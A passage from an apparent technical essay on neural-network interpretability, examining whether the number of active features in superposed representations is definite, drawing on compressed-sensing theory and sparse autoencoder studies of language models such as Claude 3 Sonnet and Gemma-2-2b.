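Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model. Guo and colleagues have since studied the model at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, more features got directions of ordinary length, until all of them did. This happens because leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount of error, while the cross-talk from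 including it decreases with the width and increases with the number of active features. The width at which every feature gets a direction grows roughly as k · log(N/k), where N is the number of features and k is the average number active. Having a direction was therefore close to all-or-nothing in these networks, even though the features that had one shared dimensions.

How much interference remains also depends on what training penalises. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, added adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to increase the network's error) to the training of a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The networks dropped more features than under ordinary training, and the dropped features tended to be those with more harmful overlaps. In another test, where 70 of the features were 30 times weaker than the other 30, adversarial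 training removed exactly those 70, while ordinary training kept every feature at the two highest sparsity levels.

### When features occur together

Most of these experiments use features that are active independently of one another, which is unrealistic because, for example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues also tried some correlated features. Features that tended to be active together had perpendicular directions when there was room and neighbouring ones when there wasn't. Features that were never active together had opposite directions, where their overlap is large but does little harm.

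Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the same kind of autoencoder on real text. They split Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Each word was a feature, with a coefficient of 1 if it appeared in the chunk and 0 if it didn't. This gave the network realistic correlations to learn from, and the researchers still knew every coefficient.

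In the trained network, "Christmas" overlapped positively with "December". When a chunk contained both words, the cross-talk from "December" raised the readout for "Christmas" and improved its reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When a chunk listed all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancelled out, so they did not produce a false reading of "Christmas".

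The effect was stronger for words associated with the Beatles, which are too rare for the network to give them much space of their own. When the researchers activated "Beatles" alone, the network reconstructed almost nothing of it. In real chunks, the output accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word appeared, and the network reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the chunks containing it than when the word was activated alone. Most of the readout must therefore have come from related words. In chunks that contained the related words but not "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false reading.

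Correlation makes this possible because it reduces the number of independent patterns in the data. If there are no more patterns than dimensions, even a network without ReLU can reconstruct every feature exactly, and the cross-talk on each feature is then a fixed proportion of that feature's value (measured from its average). A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 would get 30% of its reconstruction from its own signal and 70% from other features. Real text only approximates this condition, so networks combine the two methods. By the researchers' criterion, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words in a version with 800 dimensions, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Penalising large weights, as developers commonly do when training language models, pushed the networks towards constructive interference.

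These results suggest that cross-talk can carry information as well as cause measurement error. In a chunk that mentions only December, a raised readout for "Christmas" is misleading about whether the word appears, but it carries information about how likely the word was to appear. The coefficient is still 0 because the word isn't there. Whether the network treats "Christmas" as present depends on what the next step does with the readout. In this small network, the next step is a ReLU, which outputs zero if the bias is negative enough.

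The evidence comes from small networks trained to reconstruct lists of words. Prieto and colleagues connect it to language models by pointing to similar geometry, such as clusters of related words and the circular arrangement of the months. This connection is suggestive but indirect. If language models do rely on constructive interference, a feature's readout will tend to be lower when the features that usually occur with it are absent. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where a reader of the activations has to detect Christmas without the usual contribution from December.

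## When the set of active features can be recovered exactly

Cross-talk contaminates every readout, but a decoder can use all the readouts together. A decoder is any procedure that computes the coefficients from the activation vector. If some decoder recovers every coefficient exactly, the activation vector determines how many features are active, however misleading the separate readouts are. The fact that a feature appears slightly active would then not show that it is present to a degree.

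### Two small cases

Shi and colleagues give an example of two features that share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. A ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active. If each is active 5% of the time, the decoder explains about 95% of the variance in each feature, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

The activation vector is the single number c₁ − c₂, and each feature contributes half of that number's variance. Rescaling or shifting it can't separate the two contributions, so a linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance. Someone who used only linear readouts might wrongly conclude that the network half-represents each feature. But when both features are active, the activation vector is the same as when neither is, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two cases.

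Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane behave similarly. If only one feature is active, with positive coefficient t, its readout is t and the other two readouts are −t/2. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the active feature is recovered exactly at any strength, even though three features share two dimensions. Recovery fails completely when all three are equally active, because their vectors sum to zero.

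When two features are active, whether the count is definite depends on which combinations of coefficients are allowed. Coefficients of (1, 1, 0) give readouts of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so ReLU picks out the right features but halves their coefficients. Since equal amounts of all three features cancel, (1.3, 1.3, 0.3) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same vector as (1, 1, 0). The vector is therefore compatible with one, two or three active features. If coefficients are never negative and at most two features are ever active, only (1, 1, 0) is possible, so the count is definite even though the directions overlap just as much.

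### Why a sparse decomposition is unique

Suppose that every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if all the weights are zero. Then any activation vector can be written as a weighted sum of k or fewer feature directions in at most one way.

To prove this, suppose that two lists of coefficients, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the directions weighted by those entries add up to zero. Since the directions are independent, every entry of the difference must be zero, so the two lists are the same.

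The proof depends on the spark, which is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. The size of the overlaps doesn't matter, because two directions one degree apart are just as linearly independent as two at right angles. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives the theorem that a decomposition is unique if it uses fewer features than half the spark. The three directions at 120° have a spark of 3, so if coefficients can be negative, the theorem guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active at a time.

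Random directions have the largest spark possible, because any m of them in m dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, conclude that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to determine a list with k nonzero entries. In the example with a million features, 100 of them active, 201 dimensions would be enough. The layer's 4,096 dimensions are enough for up to 2,048 active features.

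The spark is very hard to compute for directions that are not random. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* that the calculation is generally combinatorial. A million features contain about 10⁸²⁵ different sets of 200. The mutual coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, is much easier to compute and gives a lower bound on the spark.

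To see why, suppose that s weighted directions add up to zero, and project the sum onto the direction with the largest weight. That direction contributes its full weight, while each of the other s − 1 contributes at most μ times as much. They can cancel it only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. This gives the condition stated in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), which guarantees that a decomposition is the sparsest one if

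k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

This test is far too conservative for the million-feature example. The largest overlap is 0.12, so the right-hand side is 4.7 and the test covers at most four active features. Even if the directions reached the Welch bound of 0.0156, it would cover at most 32. The decomposition into 100 features is still unique, but pairwise overlaps are not enough to prove it.

Restricted isometry, a more informative condition, concerns whole combinations of features. Peng and colleagues use half of it, the lower restricted isometry property, which requires every coefficient vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to produce an activation vector at least γ times as long, for some fixed γ > 0. The full condition also limits how much longer the activation vector can be. Under the lower property, two different coefficient vectors with at most k nonzero entries each can't produce the same activation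 vector, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and so can't produce a vector of length zero. Such coefficient vectors that differ greatly also produce activation vectors that are well apart, so a small disturbance to the activation vector can't hide a large change in the coefficients.

### Finding the active features

A unique answer may still be impractical to find. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million, far too many to try one by one. The standard alternative is basis pursuit, which considers the lists of coefficients that reproduce the activation vector exactly and selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Linear programming, a common optimisation method, finds this list efficiently.

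The list with the smallest total is often the sparsest, but not always. The earnest French article about tennis had coefficients of 2 for French and 1 for tennis, a total of 3. Coefficients of 1.25 for French and 1.25 for sarcasm produce the same activation vector with a total of 2.5, so basis pursuit would return sarcasm instead of tennis.

It does much better in large spaces with few active features. As Garg and colleagues explain, a classical result in compressed sensing (the study of how to recover sparse lists from a small number of measurements) shows that a width of order k · log(N/k) is enough. With suitable directions, basis pursuit then recovers every list with at most k nonzero entries exactly. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) gives a formula without unknown constants. For directions with independent Gaussian entries, basis pursuit recovers a given list with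 high probability if

m ≥ 2k · ln(N/k) + 5k/4 + 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 active features out of a million, the right-hand side is about 1,970, and the layer has 4,096 dimensions. At that width, the paper's formula for the chance of failure gives less than 1 in 10⁸³. Basis pursuit should therefore return exactly the 100 active features, each with a coefficient of 1, and zero for the other 999,900. Counting readouts above a threshold gave anything from 90 to 27,500 for the same activation vector.

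Basis pursuit succeeds where the threshold fails because its coefficients must together account for all 4,096 numbers. A feature's coefficient also determines how much cross-talk the feature adds to every other readout, so the cross-talk helps to identify the features that caused it.

The formula applies to a set of active features chosen without regard to the directions. A guarantee that covers every possible set, including the most awkward ones, requires more dimensions. Donoho and Tanner derive approximations for both cases that become accurate at very large sizes, and Rudelson, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, proves an explicit bound for every set. For 100 active features out of a million with random directions, the results are:

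| Guarantee | Sets of 100 features covered | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only one decomposition exists | All | 201 |
| Basis pursuit finds it (approximation) | Nearly all | 1,330 |
| Basis pursuit finds it (proved) | Any one set, chosen independently of the directions | 1,970 |
| Basis pursuit finds it (approximation) | All | 2,900 |
| Basis pursuit finds it (proved) | All | 12,500 |

The estimate of 2,900 dimensions is probably too low, because Donoho and Tanner's approximation for all sets is still optimistic at realistic sizes. With 4,096 dimensions, basis pursuit may therefore not find every possible set of 100 active features, though it would find almost any set chosen at random. The decomposition is still unique for every set of 100.

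### What one linear map can do

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas a linear map uses the same readout vector for a feature on every input. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer with width of order k² · log N is wide enough for one linear map to read every coefficient to within ε, whichever k features are active, when coefficients lie between −1 and 1. They also prove that a width of order (k²/log k) · log(N/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active features, whereas for basis pursuit it grows roughly in proportion to that number. For 100 active features out of a million, leaving out the unknown constants, the lower bound for a linear map is about 20,000 and the width for basis pursuit is about 900.

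The required width grows with k² because the bound covers the worst case. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε of cross-talk to any readout. But reducing the overlaps by a factor of k takes about k² times the width.

To show that no design avoids this, Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to the overlaps between readout vectors and feature directions. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's readout by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that such pairs are common enough for at least 2k features to each interfere this strongly with the readout of one feature. At least k of them shift the readout in the same direction, so when those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

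Adding a bias and a function such as ReLU doesn't remove this limit. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when each feature is either on or off and the decoder only has to put the active cases above a threshold. A bias and an increasing function can't help with that, because they never reverse the order of two readouts. In the example of two features in one dimension, ReLU only improved the estimated values. A threshold of 0.5 on the plain readouts would have identified the active feature just as well, and it would also have failed when both were active.

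A feature can have a definite coefficient even if no linear readout recovers it reliably. This matters for how a network uses its features, since its layers don't run basis pursuit.

### Could another set of directions give another count?

The uniqueness results so far take the feature directions as given. One objection is that a different set of directions might describe the same activation vectors equally well but give a different number of active features. Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers this objection.

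They postulate a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which there are M directions with the lower restricted isometry property, and the activation vector on every input is exactly a sum of at most K of them, with no negative coefficients. They also assume that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together, in proportions varied enough that the lists of coefficients don't all fall into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

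Under these conditions, any other dictionary (a set of directions together with a rule for assigning coefficients) that reproduces every activation vector needs more directions or more features per input than the original. No dictionary can do this with fewer than K features per input, and one with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features on some inputs. A dictionary with exactly M directions and at most K features per input is the original one, except perhaps for the order of its features.

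Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the scene. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree by itself. They then need both "sidewalktree" and a second word, "nosidewalk", where "tree" would have been enough.

The theorem shows that the most economical count is unique, but it doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more features per input. To prefer the economical count, we need a reason to think that the network builds its activation vectors from the features in the smaller dictionary.

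The richness condition also fails in an important case. A text about jazz is always a text about music, so "jazz" is never active without "music". One can then subtract some multiple λ of the music direction from the jazz direction and make up the difference by increasing music's coefficient:

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ = (c₁ + λc₂)d₁ + c₂(d₂ − λd₁)

Here feature 1 is music, feature 2 is jazz and λ is not negative. The two sides have different directions and different coefficients, so the activation vectors don't determine how strongly "music" is active. But as Peng and colleagues point out, the same features are active on the same inputs in both versions, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the number of active features.

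The theorem's strong conclusion depends on a strong postulate, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could see this as a reason to doubt the postulate. They tested some of its consequences on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a set of directions and rebuild each vector from a few of them. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 features. This supports the idea of a stable set of directions, but it is much weaker evidence that the vectors are exact sums of a few features, because a match only required an overlap of 0.7.

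### Where recovery fails

These results show that features can overlap and still have a definite count. If few enough features are active and no small set of feature directions is linearly dependent, the activation vector determines the number of nonzero coefficients, even if we don't know it. When these conditions fail, sometimes the number is only hard to find, and sometimes the activation vector doesn't determine one.

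When too many features are active, basis pursuit can fail to find the correct decomposition, or the decomposition can stop being unique. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, Donoho and Tanner's approximation implies that basis pursuit stops working at about 370 active features. The decomposition stays unique up to 2,048, so between these limits the number of active features is determinate, but basis pursuit usually can't find it. Above 2,048, some activation vectors have more than one decomposition with that many features. Above 4,096, every activation vector has a sparser alternative, because any 4,096 independent directions can be combined to produce any vector.

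Collisions can occur with far fewer active features if the directions are not random. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the directions for the months formed a rough circle. Any three directions in one plane are linearly dependent, so a perfect circle of months would reduce the spark of the whole set to 3 or less. The general theorem would then guarantee a unique decomposition only when at most one feature is active. A text that mentions no months could still have a unique sparsest decomposition, but proving it would take a more specific argument.

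A collision is the strongest case for real indeterminacy. Suppose a network adds two features whose directions in a single dimension are +1 and −1. They sum to zero, so a later layer that receives only the sum responds just as it would if neither feature were active. The computation did add two features, but the resulting activation vector gives no reason to count two rather than none.

If the activation vector contains a residual, meaning anything besides the listed features, an exact decomposition has to use some of the features to represent it. With random directions, this usually takes as many features as there are dimensions, so the exact count would be 4,096 on almost every input. A useful count has to allow some error, and it can depend on how much error is allowed.

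This dependence is harmless when the residual is small. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* also analyses a version of basis pursuit that allows for error. In the million-feature example, its bound implies that the list of recovered coefficients almost certainly differs from the true list by at most ten times the length of the residual. If the residual is shorter than 0.05, every active feature gets an estimate above 0.5 and every inactive one gets an estimate below it. But the activation vector is about 10 long, so this guarantee covers only residuals up to half a percent of its length. With a larger residual, the true coefficients may still be definite, provided there is a real difference between features and residual. If the residual consists of faint, unlisted features, the count of listed features is definite but leaves those out.

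Limited numerical precision matters less than one might expect. As Shi and colleagues explain, a layer whose m numbers lie between −R and R, in steps of δ, can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ states. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, which is less than half a bit per number in a layer of 4,096 numbers. Rounding adds a small residual and can remove a very small coefficient. If adding a feature changes none of the stored numbers after rounding, the network is in the same state as without it. Precision therefore sets a minimum size for a feature's activity, which counts against the idea that features fade out without limit.

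Finally, noise limits how small a coefficient anyone can detect. Suppose a decoder has removed all the cross-talk, but each feature's estimate still contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The highest estimate among N inactive features is then roughly √(2 ln N) · σ, or 5.3σ for a million features. If σ is 0.05, this is about 0.26. A feature with a coefficient of 0.2 would be hard to identify, because about 32 inactive features would have estimates above 0.2 by chance.

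The limit depends on the goal. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) distinguishes exact recovery of the active set from "almost full" recovery, which tolerates a small proportion of errors. *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018) derives a critical size of σ · √(2 ln(N/k) − 1), about 4.2σ in this example. Knowing that every active coefficient exceeds some size below this does not substantially reduce the best estimator's error. For exact recovery, the lowest of the 100 active estimates must exceed the highest inactive one, which requires coefficients of about √(2 ln N) · σ + √(2 ln k) · σ, or 8.3σ. For independent noise, *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018) describes a boundary below which no method can make the expected number of errors approach zero.

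The same calculation explains why thresholding the ordinary readouts in the million-feature example gave a nearly correct list of active features but never an exact one. Cross-talk acted as noise with a standard deviation of 0.156, so a coefficient of 1 was 6.4 standard deviations above zero. That is enough to find most of the active features, but less than the 8.3 needed to find all of them without a mistake.

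A coefficient below the detection limit still has a definite value. A feature with a coefficient of 0.2 is active even if 32 inactive features look equally active to an observer, and someone who could separate the noise from the features would count it correctly. In a trained network, much of this apparent noise may be content that researchers have not yet identified. Identifying it would lower the detection limit without changing the number of active features.

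## How graded feature activation is in trained language models

The example with a million features specified every direction and coefficient. In a trained language model, researchers have to estimate both from the activation vectors, and the main tool they use to do this affects how graded the features look.

### Sparse autoencoders as instruments

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a very large number of activation vectors from one layer. Its first half is a decoder that estimates each feature's coefficient much as the toy networks did, by applying a bias and ReLU to a readout, but with a learned readout vector for each feature. The second half multiplies each coefficient by a learned feature direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation vector. In the standard version, training minimises

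squared reconstruction error + λ × (the sum of the coefficients)

The second term penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. By choosing λ, researchers partly choose how many active features they find. Other autoencoders limit activity more directly. *TopK* autoencoders keep only the k largest coefficients on each token, and *JumpReLU* autoencoders set a coefficient to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which traces how multilingual models settle on a language, used JumpReLU for Google's Gemma models and TopK for Qwen and Llama.

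Basis pursuit would often recover coefficients more accurately than a sparse autoencoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the simpler autoencoder because a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder resembles one of the network's own layers, so the features it can recover are a better guide to those the next layer could recover.

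It is harder to show that the learned directions are the network's own. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small language model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others, so the interpretable features of the unshuffled model must depend partly on its training. But Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's directions match the network's. Agreement between autoencoders is somewhat better evidence. When Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on five different collections of text, any two autoencoders shared between 26 and 59% of their features.

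### Two groups or a continuum

If features were either on or off, a histogram of readout values should have a large peak at zero for inactive features and a smaller one further out for active features. The autoencoder's coefficients can't be used to test this, because the autoencoder itself produces the zeros. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a gap between zero and the threshold regardless of how the network's own values are distributed.

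The readout values are more informative before thresholding. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) plots them for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, using the directions from four autoencoders that averaged 10, 200, 750 and 2,000 active features per token. With 10 or 2,000, the histogram was a wide bell shape around zero, and with 200 it was a much narrower one. With 750, the central peak was narrower still and a second hump appeared at readouts above 10. The model and layer were the same each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some of the learned directions fit single features well while others mix several.

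A single peak doesn't rule out on-or-off features either. In the million-feature example, where every coefficient was 0 or 1, a histogram of all the readouts would have a second peak at 1, but it would be only about a ten-thousandth as high as the peak at zero. On an ordinary scale, the histogram would look like one smooth curve. Real features also differ in typical strength, so pooling them in one histogram would blur the second peak further.

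Bricken and colleagues did find two clear peaks, but in how much a feature raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. The feature they examined responds to Arabic script. It had almost no effect on the scores of most tokens, but a separate small group of Arabic characters had their scores raised much more. These effects depend on the network's weights, so the two peaks show that the feature promotes a distinct set of tokens, but not that the feature is either on or off.

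### What weak activations respond to

Weak activations of a feature may not carry the same content as strong ones, so there is less reason to count them in the same way. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a language model's single layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. That share was 98% when the activation was above 5, but 25% when the feature was barely active.

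If the feature stands for Arabic script, a share of 25% means that three quarters of the weakest activations were false alarms. But 25% is also about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, so even the weakest activations were evidence of Arabic. The figures imply that the feature was active on at most about one in 3,300 non-Arabic tokens. False alarms still made up most of the weakest activations because the data contained so many non-Arabic tokens.

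Some of a feature's apparent false alarms are errors in the test used to check it. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used an automatic test that accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When they examined a sample of cases where the feature and the test disagreed, they found that in all but two the feature had responded to DNA that the test rejected, for example because the sequence contained spaces.

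Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on a full-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For about 1,000 activations of each of four features, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the feature's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations consistently matched the descriptions, and weaker ones matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active for instructions about which holes to pass a mechanical part through.

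Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations, which have different consequences for counting:

- The model may use strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is. Gradation would then be part of the content.
- Interference may make it hard for the model to activate a feature on exactly the right examples. The weak activity would be real, but a side effect of the shared space.
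- The autoencoder may separate features poorly, or the researchers' description may be slightly wrong. The network's own features could then be much more clear-cut than the measurements.

They also found that rounding small activations down to zero could make features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. This suggests that many of the weakest activations contribute little to the activation vector. Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations, because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but a count gives a barely active feature the same weight as the strongest one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, estimates by eye from the published graph that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than 10% of that feature's activations. If this is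 typical, weak activations make up most of any count that includes everything above zero.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to eliminate weak feature activations, using SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model. In an ordinary dictionary, one feature's activations in the top 70% of its range occurred inside the documentation of Python programs, while its weaker activations occurred in all sorts of contexts. They then trained dictionaries in which every coefficient had to be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the model predicted text less accurately when they replaced the layer's output with the dictionary's.

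The binary dictionaries also contained a few features that were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of these. When they weighted features by how often they were active, ordinary dictionaries were slightly more interpretable than binary ones. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information previously held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. If so, weak activations are more than noise. But forcing every coefficient to 0 or 1 also removes the difference between strong and very strong activations, which may explain the loss of accuracy. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that the weakest activations can be discarded with little loss.

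### How many features are active on one token

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use, compared with about 1 million in the smallest. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. All three had the same penalty on activity, which would help keep these averages similar, so the similarity may not reflect a stable property of the model.

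The average number of active features depends heavily on the dictionary's settings. The four dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared had averages from 10 to 2,000 on the same layer of the same model. Researchers had usually treated the average as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct value, and that a dictionary with the wrong one learns the wrong directions.

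They first demonstrated this on artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of which were active at once on average. An autoencoder set to use 11 features at once learned the true directions. One set to use 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others together, and one set to use 5 learned only mixtures.

One of their calculations shows why. It uses two features at right angles, each with a coefficient of 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time and with feature 2 another 40%, and the autoencoder may use only one direction per input. If the autoencoder keeps the true directions, it rebuilds feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone but misses feature 2 when both occur, for an expected error of 0.4. If it replaces the first direction with a 60:40 mixture of the two, it makes a small error in both cases, but the expected error falls to 0.154, so training favours the mixture.

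The mixture creates a partial activation that isn't in the network. When only feature 2 is active, the mixed direction has a readout of 0.55, although the true directions don't overlap at all. An observer who mistook the mixed direction for feature 1 would conclude that feature 1 was about half active, when its coefficient was zero. At least some of the gradation in published measurements probably comes from this kind of mixing, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most openly available autoencoders have settings below 100, which they consider too low.

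Mixed directions resemble one another, so the average overlap between learned directions should be lowest near the correct setting. On the artificial data it was lowest at 11. In real models there is no known answer to compare with, but the overlap rose sharply when the setting fell below about 200, both in Gemma-2-2b and in Llama-3.2-1b, a similarly small model from Meta. Settings around this value also did best on more than 100 tests of whether a few features are enough to identify a concept in a text. For the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct average at about 200 to 250. (The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so with a million random directions this would be slightly more than basis pursuit can handle, though the decomposition could still be unique.)

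This is the best available evidence that the number of active features is a fact about the network. On the artificial data, JumpReLU autoencoders settled close to 11 active features over a wide range of penalties, as one would expect if they were detecting something real. But the data was built so that each feature was either active or not, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if features faded out gradually. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of settings above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend their measure more for ruling out bad settings, especially low ones, than for finding an exact optimum. The measure also estimates an average over many tokens, and that average could be near 200 even if no single token had an exact number of active features.

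Very common features complicate the count further. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. It studies such features in Gemma 2 2B and argues that they are real. Dense features are active on so many tokens that including them changes the count on almost every token.

### Effective numbers of features

Some researchers avoid thresholds by using a measure that gives weak features less weight. Deng, Tao and Benton tested several measures on artificial data in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023). Counting nonzero coefficients gave numbers that were too high, and they did not find it robust. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one worked better. If all the active features are equally strong, this gives the number of active features. For the French article about tennis, with coefficients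 of 2 and 1, it gives (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

This measure and a related one were accurate for up to about 20 active features, then levelled off. Deng and colleagues applied the related measure to small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families and found that all the layers they examined were sparser than random data. The first and last layers of the BERT models were the sparsest. If the true number of active features in newer models is around 200, these measures would badly underestimate it.

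Another approach uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each feature's activation over a large sample of text and divide by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share p. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

F equals n when n features have equal shares, and is smaller when the shares are unequal. For the single French article, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so F is about 1.89.

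So the same article has two active features, but its effective number of features is 1.5 by one measure and 1.89 by another. An effective number describes how activity is distributed among features. One can calculate it whether or not the underlying count is definite, so the fractions don't show that the count of two is unsettled. Political scientists calculate an effective number of parties in a similar way, and a parliament with 3.2 effective parties still contains a whole number of parties.

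Bereska and colleagues also use their measure to describe a layer's behaviour over a whole sample, so it can't give the number active on one token. In the second layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 21,000 features were active at some point, but the effective number was only 5,600 according to the text of the paper. (A figure caption puts it at 10,000.)

Bereska and colleagues compare the risk of overcounting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In a small network trained on a logical task, the effective number of features levelled off as the autoencoder's dictionary grew, provided the penalty on activity was large enough. With a weak penalty, the number kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into finer and finer pieces. They conclude that comparisons between networks are meaningful if the settings are the same,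 but that the absolute number depends on the settings.

### When strength carries content

If the network uses the strength of an activation as information, graded activation doesn't rule out a definite count, because a feature that can activate at many strengths is still one feature.

Bricken and colleagues found some evidence that how strongly a feature is active matters. When they removed the Arabic feature from the activation vector, the model predicted Arabic text less accurately, both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. The effect was larger in the stronger cases. This is almost inevitable in a one-layer model, because the output depends nearly linearly on the feature's coefficient, and they acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for deeper models. The loss of accuracy in the binary dictionaries is more general evidence,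 although those dictionaries were also harder to train.

None of these results shows whether activation strength represents confidence, intensity or something else. If a feature is half as active on one Arabic text as on another, that does not indicate that the first text is half in Arabic.

In other cases, the relative strengths of several features represent a position on a curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues which found that language models represent some concepts in circles. Suppose that the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, about 51° apart, and that a dictionary has one direction for each day. When the activation vector points to Tuesday, the readout is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the other four days. With a threshold of 0.5, three features would therefore count as active,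 although the network represents only one day.

The number also depends on how finely the dictionary divides the circle. If it had 14 directions, the same activation vector would produce five readouts above 0.5. If it described the circle with two perpendicular axes and allowed negative coefficients, it would need at most two nonzero coefficients. The count may be definite within any one of these dictionaries, but it is a count of the parts of a description, not of separate things the network represents. The strengths of the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday features together specify a single position on the circle, so the Monday and Wednesday strengths can't usefully be read as faint traces of those days.

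### What the dictionaries leave out

Every autoencoder also leaves part of the activation vector unexplained. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the three autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance. If the figure is exactly 65%, the residual is typically about 59% as long as the activation vector, measured from the average, because length scales with the square root of variance. The guarantee for basis pursuit in the million-feature example allowed a residual of only half a percent. Some of the residual is the autoencoder's error, which a better decoder would reduce, but these dictionaries are far from meeting the conditions under which anyone can prove the count is right.

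*Language Defaults Before Content* points out that experiments on a dictionary's features necessarily leave out the residual, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the accuracy of the reconstruction limits what they can establish. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%.

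They expect the rest to consist partly of a long tail of rare features, so each further improvement takes more features than the last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2024 study suggesting that some of the error is nonlinear. Rare features missing from the dictionary would make the true number of active features higher than the reported number. Nonlinear structure could not be included in the count, because it has no directions of its own.

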